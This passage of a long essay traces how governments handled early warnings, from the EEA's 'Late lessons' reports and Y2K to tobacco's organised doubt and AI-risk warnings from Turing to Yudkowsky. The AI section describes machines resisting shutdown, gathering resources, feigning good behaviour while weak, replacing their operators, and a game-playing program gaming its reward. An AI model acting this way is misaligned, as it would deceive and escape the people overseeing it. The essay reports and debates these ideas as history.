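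Sagan reached millions of people by going to the public first, while governments were arguing about new missiles, but this also gave critics a reason to treat the theory as propaganda. When other scientists calculated a milder cooling in 1986, some opponents spoke as if the danger had gone away. Even the milder cooling could have ruined harvests and starved far more people than the bombs would have killed.

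## 2001 to 2013: counting missed warnings and false alarms

Carl Sagan's opponents treated nuclear winter as a scare, and people who oppose a new rule often say that most scares come to nothing. In 2001 and 2013 the European Environment Agency, which supplies information to European Union policymakers, published two collections of case histories that suggest the opposite. In a study in the second collection, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 warnings that critics had dismissed as false alarms and judged that only four of them were. The study considerably weakens the critics' case, but it doesn't show that fewer than 5 per cent of all warnings are false.

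### The *Late lessons* reports

The fourteen histories in the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* all concern hazards that scientists already understood well. Most of the contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had helped discover the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had helped set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases. They knew the evidence thoroughly but also had strong views, as the European Environment Agency told its readers.

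The European Environment Agency asked every contributor the same four questions, about the first warning, the response, its costs and benefits, and the lessons. *Twelve late lessons* describes the question about costs and benefits as the hardest. Most contributors were technical specialists, and the editors saw no credible way to reduce the arguments for and against a decision to one figure. The histories are therefore better evidence of how long governments waited than of the costs of waiting. The wait usually lasted years or decades, and sometimes more than a century. In many cases somebody had adequate information well before the government acted, but it did not reach the right officials in time, or they discounted it.

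The editors drew twelve lessons, most of them about how governments gather and use information. They advised governments to monitor health and the environment over long periods, to compare a product with its alternatives, to listen to workers and other lay people, and to keep regulators independent of the industries they regulate. Mad cow disease shows why monitoring matters. Vets identified the disease in British cattle in 1986, and the agriculture ministry relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. No experiment to test this began until 1989, and it eventually showed that cows did pass the disease to their calves.

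The editors also suggested a partial answer to Collingridge's knowledge problem. Before 1974 nobody could have listed ozone loss among the possible effects of CFCs, but chemists already knew that the gases lasted a very long time and spread everywhere. Any harm they did would therefore take many years to stop. A regulator can measure how long a substance persists without knowing what it will do, and can treat persistence as a reason for care. But some persistent substances are harmless, so this rule would also produce false alarms.

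The second volume added leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke, along with newer subjects such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee, who edited both volumes, counted only five precautionary actions in their 34 case studies. One was France's 1984 ban on tributyltin, a chemical in ship paint that harmed shellfish. Governments also acted promptly against a hormone drug given to pregnant women, a chemical used to make plastic and a pesticide, after doctors or victims reported between four and seven cases of harm. The drug and the plastics chemical had caused very rare cancers, and the pesticide had reduced men's sperm counts. Such small clusters are easy to notice, whereas the lung cancers caused by asbestos were hard to distinguish from those caused by smoking.

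The first volume contains only missed warnings, so readers can't use it to judge how often governments should act on warnings. The editors knew this and invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms to include. One suggestion was *Facts versus fears*, an American publication with about 25 examples. When the editors offered to print the strongest half-dozen, the people who had recommended it declined, because the examples had not stood up to closer examination. This reflects slightly poorly on the critics, but the search was limited because the editors asked only one side for examples.

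### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A proper search for false alarms came later, first in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) and then in the agency's second volume. The researchers searched books, articles and websites for cases that somebody had called a false alarm, a health scare or over-regulation. They also interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

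In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner accepted a case only if it passed two tests. First, a regulator had to have imposed a measure against the suspected risk, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Official advice and further research did not count. Second, later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent, a phrase borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on whose scale it starts at 67 per cent. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national ones, and used individual journal articles only when they found neither.

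| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

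The people who had called the 28 real risks imaginary were embarrassingly wrong about some of them, including ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

### Swine flu and the other three

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Specialists had several reasons to expect an epidemic the following winter. New strains tended to appear at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next. Some researchers thought big epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977, and others thought deadly strains came back after 60 or 70 years. As far as anyone knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

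In March a committee of the government's Center for Disease Control favoured vaccinating the whole country. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until an epidemic looked more likely. Collingridge would soon recommend choices like this, which could be corrected later, but the committee never properly discussed it in the meeting. The centre's director, David Sencer, and a few others reportedly considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in the 1957 epidemic only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the big outbreaks.

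President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million for a vaccination programme against swine flu. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers. Four had minor symptoms and two had none, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The programme went ahead. By mid-December, after about 40 million vaccinations, the centre had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of those patients had died. About one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people had developed the disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

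The federal government spent more than $100 million on the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, and the states spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which cost roughly another $100 million, including $83 million in compensation. The 1968 epidemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth its total cost of about $224 million as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 11 per cent, ignoring inflation. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction given what people knew in 1976, even though the money looks wasted now. It is easier to criticise officials for failing to discuss storing the vaccine.

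Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning on products that contained it. Scientists later found that the cancer arose through a mechanism that appears not to operate in people, and the requirement ended in 2000. After southern corn leaf blight destroyed much of the American maize crop in 1970, the Department of Agriculture arranged for extra planting in 1971. The disease returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather was different.

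Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with radiation. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to use it on canned bacon, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. That was reasonable at the time, as Hansen and Tickner say, but they count the case as a false alarm because regulators were slow to approve irradiation even as the evidence of its safety grew. The World Health Organization declared it safe for consumers in 1981. The delay may have led to more food poisoning, though many shoppers did not want irradiated food anyway, and cleaner factories could have prevented some of the same illness.

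Only irradiation and saccharin involved warnings about a technology. The other two were forecasts of disease, and one of them led farmers to plant more maize, which is not what people usually mean by overcautious regulation.

### What four out of 88 can tell us

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. In their table, though, the share of false alarms depends heavily on which cases are counted. Counting only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms raises it from under 5 per cent to 12.5 per cent. If all 11 of the alarms that led to no regulation were also false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent. That is probably too high, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. If half of the 32 unsettled cases also proved false, the share would reach 31 out of 75, or 41 per cent.

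The four false alarms don't include the scare over the MMR vaccine, which was a harmful false alarm in the ordinary sense. The definition leaves it out because health agencies never restricted the vaccine and kept recommending it. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper on twelve children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and ten of the paper's thirteen authors withdrew their support for the interpretation in 2004. By then many British parents had refused the vaccine, and measles later spread among children who had missed it.

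The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to identify. At the time of the study, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Because it is so hard to show that something is harmless, a mistaken warning about a chemical can stay in the unsettled group permanently.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) praised the idea of the study but objected that its criteria label many highly uncertain risks as "real". The table gives him some support. It lists monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk. It also classes the evidence on mad cow disease as unsettled, although the agency's first volume had devoted a chapter to the disease as a missed warning. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently,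 and they published the full list so that others could try.

Even if every warning on the list were sorted correctly, the result would not be an error rate, because the list contains only warnings that critics had chosen to complain about. To find out how often warnings are wrong, someone would have to collect every warning from sources such as the medical journals and factory inspectors' reports of 1970, before knowing how any of them turned out, and then follow them for forty years. In the earlier example of the invented solvent, this would include all 60 letters, not just the few that became famous.

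The study is a good test of the critics' claims, because they were looking for needless regulation and had every reason to pick strong examples. If most regulation of suspected risks were needless, they should have been able to find more than four clear cases.

But needless rules may be rare partly because regulators seldom act early. Hansen and Tickner point out that American and European agencies must get past courts, cost-benefit tests and industry lawyers before they can restrict anything. An agency that acts only on strong evidence will impose few needless rules. If governments followed the advice to act sooner, on weaker evidence, they would impose more. Acting sooner could still be worthwhile, but a count taken under slow regulators can't show how many false alarms there would be under quick ones.

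### When the remedy does harm

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, two American specialists in risk policy, had raised a different objection in the 1990s. A measure against one danger (the "target risk") can create or increase another (the "countervailing risk"). A rule may therefore do more harm than good even when the original warning was correct, and a count of false alarms would miss such a rule.

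Graham gave the example of nuclear power, arguing that precaution had stopped the construction of new American reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and left the country heavily dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the collapse in construction began earlier and had mostly financial causes. Of 191 nuclear projects under way or planned in 1974, utilities had deferred 122 and cancelled nine by late 1975. They are right that fear of accidents was only one cause. But their own verdict leaves out deaths from coal smoke, even though they say critics defined the risks of nuclear power too narrowly by ignoring its waste and cost.

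Hansen and Tickner give a better answer with the case of nitrites, which producers add to bacon and ham. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban might have killed people. American regulators instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance that blocks the harmful reaction. Within about twenty years the amount of nitrite left in cured meat had fallen by four-fifths, with no loss of protection against botulism.

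Graham and Wiener (2008) commented on this line of work in *The precautionary principle and risk–risk tradeoffs*, and Hansen and Tickner responded in the same journal. In the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner treat countervailing risks as a reason to compare the alternatives before acting, not as a reason to wait. That is good advice, but it assumes that regulators can foresee what the alternatives will do, and the knowledge problem applies to substitutes too. The agency's first volume has a chapter on MTBE, a petrol additive that refiners adopted partly to replace lead and that later contaminated groundwater. The switch was still worthwhile, since MTBE has done far less damage than lead did.

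### Bicycles, radio and television

People who think false alarms are common often have other cases in mind, which sociologists call moral panics. Stanley Cohen made the term popular in 1972 for public alarm out of proportion to any threat. In the 1890s some doctors warned that cycling would give women "bicycle face", a permanently strained expression from the effort of keeping their balance. In 1896 Charlotte Smith, who led a women's charity in Washington, claimed that bicycles were leading young women into vice. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Similar complaints about television followed in the 1950s.

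Some of these claims were warnings in the sense used here, because they gave reasons that somebody could check. An official who doubted that bicycle face existed could have looked at cyclists. In 2008, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro checked one fear about television. Television had reached some American cities years before others, so they could compare children who had grown up with it to children who had not. An extra year of television before school age did not lower teenagers' test scores, and may have raised them very slightly.

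Other complaints were about how people ought to live. Smith objected to young women riding unsupervised, and no measurement could have shown whether she was right. So it makes little sense to compare her accuracy with that of Lucy Deane, the factory inspector who named a trade and an injury in 1898.

The warnings about television also varied in quality. In a 1999 trial at two Californian primary schools, children at one school took lessons on watching less television and gained less excess weight than children at the other. The vague fear that television was bad for children turned out to be wrong about test scores but right, to a modest degree, about weight, so calling the whole episode a panic is misleading.

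These stories probably show that loosely supported warnings are often false, and that the more familiar kind of regulation rarely follows such warnings. But the people who tell these stories chose scares that now look silly, just as the agency chose warnings that had proved right for its first volume. Neither list is useful for estimating how many new warnings will turn out to be true.

### The Year 2000 bug

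When the European Environment Agency looked for false alarms in 2001, the Year 2000 computer bug was one of the few candidates anyone could name. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about two-digit years in 1971. Few managers paid attention until the 1990s, when the Canadian engineer Peter de Jager began campaigning about the problem with a 1993 article headed "Doomsday 2000".

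Companies and governments then spent an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide finding and correcting the dates. Some commentators predicted power cuts, bank failures and falling aircraft. Very little happened on 1 January 2000. One of the more serious failures was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, where a program miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

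The quiet New Year in 2000 could mean that the Y2K repairs had worked or that the danger had been small. One way to tell is to look at places that made few repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea had reportedly done much less than Britain or the United States, yet they also had few serious problems. Many small firms that had done nothing carried on as usual too. Critics take this as evidence that most of the money spent on repairs was wasted.

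The comparison is weaker than it looks because countries that started late could use software that American companies had already corrected and copy methods that others had worked out. Some of them also depended less on old computers. Perhaps most importantly, a small shop whose invoices carry the wrong date can fix the program the next morning, but a bank with millions of linked accounts may not be able to. The small firms' success is therefore weak evidence of what the banks needed to do.

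Better evidence was available before the date. Engineers set computers' clocks forward to January 2000 and found that many programs failed, so the warning about the defect was sound. Nobody could run the same test on a whole economy, so the predictions of general collapse remained guesses, and they were probably much too gloomy. The warning was a self-defeating prophecy where engineers repaired programs that would have failed badly, and a false alarm where they replaced equipment that would have worked or could have been repaired later for less. No one knows how much of the $300 billion was spent on each.

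### Organised doubt

Organised doubt is a campaign by a product's sellers to make the evidence against it look weaker than it is. The makers of leaded petrol did this from the 1920s, and the cigarette companies made it routine.

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published studies that strongly linked smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they placed a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. A 1969 memo at one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, described the approach with the words "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about dangers they understood. The first binding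 American control, a mild warning on cigarette packets, had come in 1966, 16 years after the studies. Gee estimates that governments took more than 40 years to apply what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer.

Oil companies followed a similar course on climate change. Exxon's scientists studied global warming from the late 1970s, and in 2023 Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues found that most of the company's internal forecasts had been accurate. Yet in 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as the day when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science, and in 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". The first binding international limits on greenhouse gases took effect in 2005, 26 years after a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much the planet would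 warm.

It is easy to create doubt about a risk because of the way scientists handle chance. They usually call a result significant only if luck alone would produce one at least as strong no more than one time in 20, which guards against reporting effects that aren't there. If a chemical doubles the risk of a disease from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, a study of 200 exposed and 200 unexposed workers will find about four cases in the exposed group and two in the other, a difference that luck could easily explain. With 5,000 workers in each group, the figures would be about 100 and 50, which luck almost certainly could not explain. A manufacturer can pay for ten of the small studies and truthfully announce that nearly all of them found no significant effect.

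The campaign then works by keeping the evidence below the level officials feel they need to act. Its effect depends on what the law requires. The European Environment Agency cites a Swedish law of 1973 that let regulators restrict a chemical on scientific suspicion alone and required the manufacturer to show beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe, so uncertainty worked against the seller. Under Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, critics had to prove harm, so sales could continue for as long as the evidence was uncertain.

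Governments often leave the study of hazards to others. According to Gee, the European Union spent about €28.5 billion over two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and only about 3 per cent of it went to studying their possible dangers.

Organised efforts to spread doubt also affected the list of 88 cases. One of the list's main sources was the writer Steven Milloy, who had run a group promoting "sound science" that a public relations firm set up for the cigarette maker Philip Morris in 1993. He supplied two of the three entries on second-hand smoke. Weak examples like these made the list longer without adding genuine false alarms, which is another reason four out of 88 looks so low.

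These campaigns explain only part of the delay over tobacco and climate. Nicotine is addictive, governments liked the tax revenue, and whole economies run on fossil fuels. Accusing people of manufacturing doubt can also silence honest critics. The committee member who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine was right to object, and so were the British researchers who thought a pandemic unlikely. Doubters deserve more trust if they publish all their results and say the same thing in private as in public. The cigarette companies failed that test badly, but outsiders could show this only after lawsuits and leaks revealed the companies' internal papers.

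Companies also find it hard to stop selling harmful products. In the European Environment Agency's second volume, Tee Guidotti, who wrote about the toxic metal beryllium, blames "fear, denial and risk of loss". A firm that admits after thirty years that its product is deadly faces claims from three times as many customers as one that admits it after ten. Guidotti suggests forgiving some past liabilities so that companies can change course. That might well lead them to respond sooner, but people who were already ill would lose some compensation.

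## 1951 to 2022: warnings about AI before there was much to regulate

Warnings about AI came decades before the machines they described, whereas asbestos and CFCs had been on sale for years before anyone warned about them. In 1951, when Britain had only a handful of computers, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control. Over the next seventy years, several well-informed people explained how AI might escape human control. They were right about more than their critics acknowledged, but for most of that time they could not identify a machine that officials should restrict.

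### Turing and Wiener

Turing (1951) gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. Turing gave no date and suggested no precautions. Butler, by contrast, had called in 1863 for people to destroy every machine, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012).

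Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more practical argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed out that a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did it. Just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he brakes, people may not know "until too late, when to turn it off".

Speed is most dangerous when the machine has the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Similarly, a machine trained on war games might win on points but destroy the country if the rules left out what the country wanted.

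Wiener had some evidence in an IBM program that learned to play draughts by adjusting the weight it gave to features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat Arthur Samuel, who had written it. Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* the same year. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer chose.

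Samuel was right that machines have no will, but the bottle factory doesn't need one to cause harm. The harm comes from following its owner's instructions, which were wrong. Samuel's own program also shows that a programmer can write every rule and still not foresee the program's moves.

Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears largely unjustified. Samuel's case against Wiener's forecasts was stronger. In an old newspaper report reproduced by the website Afflictor, Wiener guessed that robot factories would become established in 10 or 20 years, and Samuel noted that they had still not fully arrived by 1981. But some of the forecasts were good. Wiener reported that friends expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and it took about 23.

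A stock market crash on 6 May 2010 fitted Wiener's main argument. An American investment fund was using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of share-index contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. Prices collapsed within minutes, then began to recover after software at the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Economists still dispute how much the fund's order contributed. Within weeks, American regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares. Nobody could have written such a rule in 1960, because no exchange traded by computer then.

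Wiener did try to reach people who could act, and decided to move from secrecy about his work to "the greatest publicity" (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). But in a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he complained that trade union officials were unprepared for anything beyond wages and working conditions. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, The New York Times asked him for an essay in 1949 and he wrote two drafts, but the paper never printed it.

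### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

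Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which was too strong. If each machine is 10 per cent better at design than the one before, then after 50 generations the latest is about 117 times as good as the first designer. But if improvements get harder to find, so that each gain is only half the previous one, ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. Good gave no evidence about which case is more realistic.

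Good warned about such a machine but also argued for building it, and he opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on doing so early. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the world and put the machine's value at a million Keyneses, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might do harm on the same scale. James Barrat, who wrote a book about AI risk in 2013, reported that by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction".

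The machine Good described was fairly close to the systems people worry about now. He expected a vast artificial neural network, with many parts working in parallel, that would learn from reward and punishment and handle ordinary language easily. But his date was wrong. *I. J. Good*, an entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, quotes him as saying that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century.

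In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the subject, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. As lukeprog quotes him, it could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid and later replace them with robots. The Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations devoted to the subject, opened in 2000 and at first aimed to speed AI up.

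### Joy's essay and Bostrom's book

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached a much larger audience with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired published in April 2000. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because each might produce things that copy themselves. One escaped organism or machine can become millions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. These technologies also needed knowledge more than rare materials like uranium, so a small group might misuse them. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as they were in 2000, enough to make intelligent robots possible.

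Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, with inspections to check that they had. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied the same year that he had "tunnel vision". They argued that he had projected the technology forward but left out the forces that shape it, such as governments, courts, markets and protest movements. They cited genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until the public turned against it.

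This is a good answer to Joy's sense that disaster was nearly inevitable, but a weaker reason to ignore him, because governments and protesters usually act only after someone has warned them of a danger. Joy's remedy also needed everyone to take part, as did Leo Szilard's plan for secrecy about uranium, which failed when one laboratory declined to join. No government gave up any AI research because of Joy's essay.

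The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was entirely about AI. In a review, Brundage (2015) found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work. Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely capable and still have almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paper clips. Whatever the goal, it would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it succeed. It might also behave well while it was weak, because people would shut it down if it didn't.

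If Bostrom was right about this last point, years of good behaviour would prove little, even though a clean record is usually the strongest evidence that a new product is safe. But the argument is also hard to refute, because someone who accepts it can read both good and bad behaviour as signs of danger. Researchers would instead have to examine how the machine works inside, or test it when it can't tell that they are testing it.

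Much of the book is about a hypothetical machine with one explicit goal. Later language models were trained on human writing and could usually interpret instructions as intended. That makes the paper-clip example look dated, though a system that interprets an instruction correctly may still not follow it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter on AI. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter welcomed the benefits of AI and asked for more research on keeping it reliable and useful, but it did not ask governments to control anything. Musk gave $10 million for this research, and the institute made its first 37 grants that summer.

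### Why so little happened

| Warning | Danger | Proposed response | What an official could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines outstrip people and take control | None | Nothing |
| Wiener, 1960 | Fast machines pursue a badly chosen goal | Understand machines as they develop, and choose their purposes carefully | A program that beat its author at draughts |
| Good, 1965 and 1970 | Machines design ever better machines | An association to discuss safeguards | Only the logic |
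| Joy, 2000 | Robots, germs or tiny machines copy themselves | Give up some research | The genetic part, to some extent |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A capable machine resists correction | Solve the control problem first | Only small examples |
| Open letter, 2015 | AI systems do not do what people want | More research | Faults in existing software |

Wiener's article is the strongest candidate for the first credible warning about AI, because his evidence was an existing draughts program that anyone could have asked IBM to demonstrate. But the program harmed nobody, so an official who took Wiener seriously in 1960 had no product to restrict or casualties to count. This was an extreme form of the knowledge problem, and it would be unfair to call the early officials negligent.

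Some researchers thought computers would always be tools. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener, a Dr Fano compares a computer to a knife, which can be a weapon but nobody would think of banning. The comparison fits a machine that does nothing until someone uses it better than it fits Wiener's bottle factory.

AI researchers also had a record of bad predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and most British funding for AI soon disappeared. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 predictions of when AI would match people, and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

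Earlier alarms about computers had also faded. A 1974 article reposted by Symmetrical Data Security (2023) described "the great computer craze" of the late 1950s and the 1960s, when the physicist Edward Teller foresaw an automatic world ruled by machines and the Wall Street Journal asked whether trade unions were finished. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) placed such fears in a tradition that included the stories of Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice.

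When Bostrom's book revived the subject, several leading researchers said it was too early to worry. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2016 a White House committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do much the same things in the short run, mainly fund safety research, whether or not the fears were justified. That was reasonable if the danger was decades away, but it also meant that nobody had to decide what evidence would justify doing more.

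Warnings about software that analyses faces got a quicker response than warnings about superintelligence. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for telling men from women in photographs. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other departments from using facial recognition. The ban covered only one city, and fear of surveillance had at least as much to do with it as error rates did. Still, the council had a product in use, a measured fault and a simple rule to vote on, while the people who warned about superintelligence had none of these.

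By 2016 researchers could show Wiener's problem on a small scale. OpenAI, an AI company, trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program drove in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. This result gave officials no basis for regulation, but a research agency could have funded more such experiments fairly cheaply.

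### Smoke under the door

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, argued that waiting for clearer evidence would fail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky thought that no event short of AGI itself would make people feel free to act on the danger.

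His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, only one in ten reported it. When three real students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student had acted independently, with the same 75 per cent chance of reporting it as a student alone, each group would have had a 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent, chance of doing so.

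Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each student tries to look calm while checking the others' reactions, and sees people who look calm for the same reason. A fire alarm solves this, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

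He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be more like smoke than a fire alarm. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about computers, but also that chess was easier than they had thought. Anyone who wants to stay calm can decide that the next achievement was easier than expected too. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an entry on a question-and-answer website, lists chess, Go, making art and driving cars among the feats that people once proposed as signs. It says that AI has now managed them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent.

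People also could not rely on experts to announce that AGI was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one doubted that any program would score 80 or 90 per cent on a set of hard questions about what pronouns refer to. The forecast seems to have held, but only just, since programs reached about 90 per cent in 2019.

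He also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their middle estimate was 44 years. Others were asked nearly the same question, when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their middle estimate was 121 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the researchers were guessing. A reader replied that the second group had first estimated dates for several single occupations, which probably pushed their final answer later, though 77 years is a large difference for the order of the questions to explain.

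The experiment supports Yudkowsky less firmly than he suggests. The groups were small, and most of the students who stayed put said they had not thought there was a fire. They took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been hiding their embarrassment, but they may also have taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. If so, people need better information more than they need permission to act.

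Grace replied to the essay in 2021, in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed that people hold back for fear of looking silly, but doubted that they need one decisive event to overcome that fear. Societies often act on dangers that have no alarm, including climate change. Concern can build gradually as evidence accumulates and more respected people say openly that they are worried, until agreeing with them is no longer embarrassing. She thought it more useful to make it easier for people to say they are worried than to wait for an alarm or despair that none will come.

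Earlier cases support her. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and biologists paused gene-splicing experiments before anyone had fallen ill. In both cases a few respected scientists put their names to a clear statement, which made it safer for others to agree. The 2015 letter did something similar for AI researchers.

Yet concern may grow too slowly. Laws on climate change followed decades of discussion, and if AI improves quickly, there may not be that much time. Even if Yudkowsky is right that no alarm will come, he may be wrong that people will not act without one. It is also unclear whether the AI incidents of 2026 will serve as an alarm.

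### How to judge an ignored warner

Without an alarm, officials have to decide which worried people deserve a hearing. *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, proposed a method for deciding. Clarke was an American counter-terrorism official who had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001, and Eddy was a former diplomat. They studied people whose warnings had been ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and looked for what the cases had in common.

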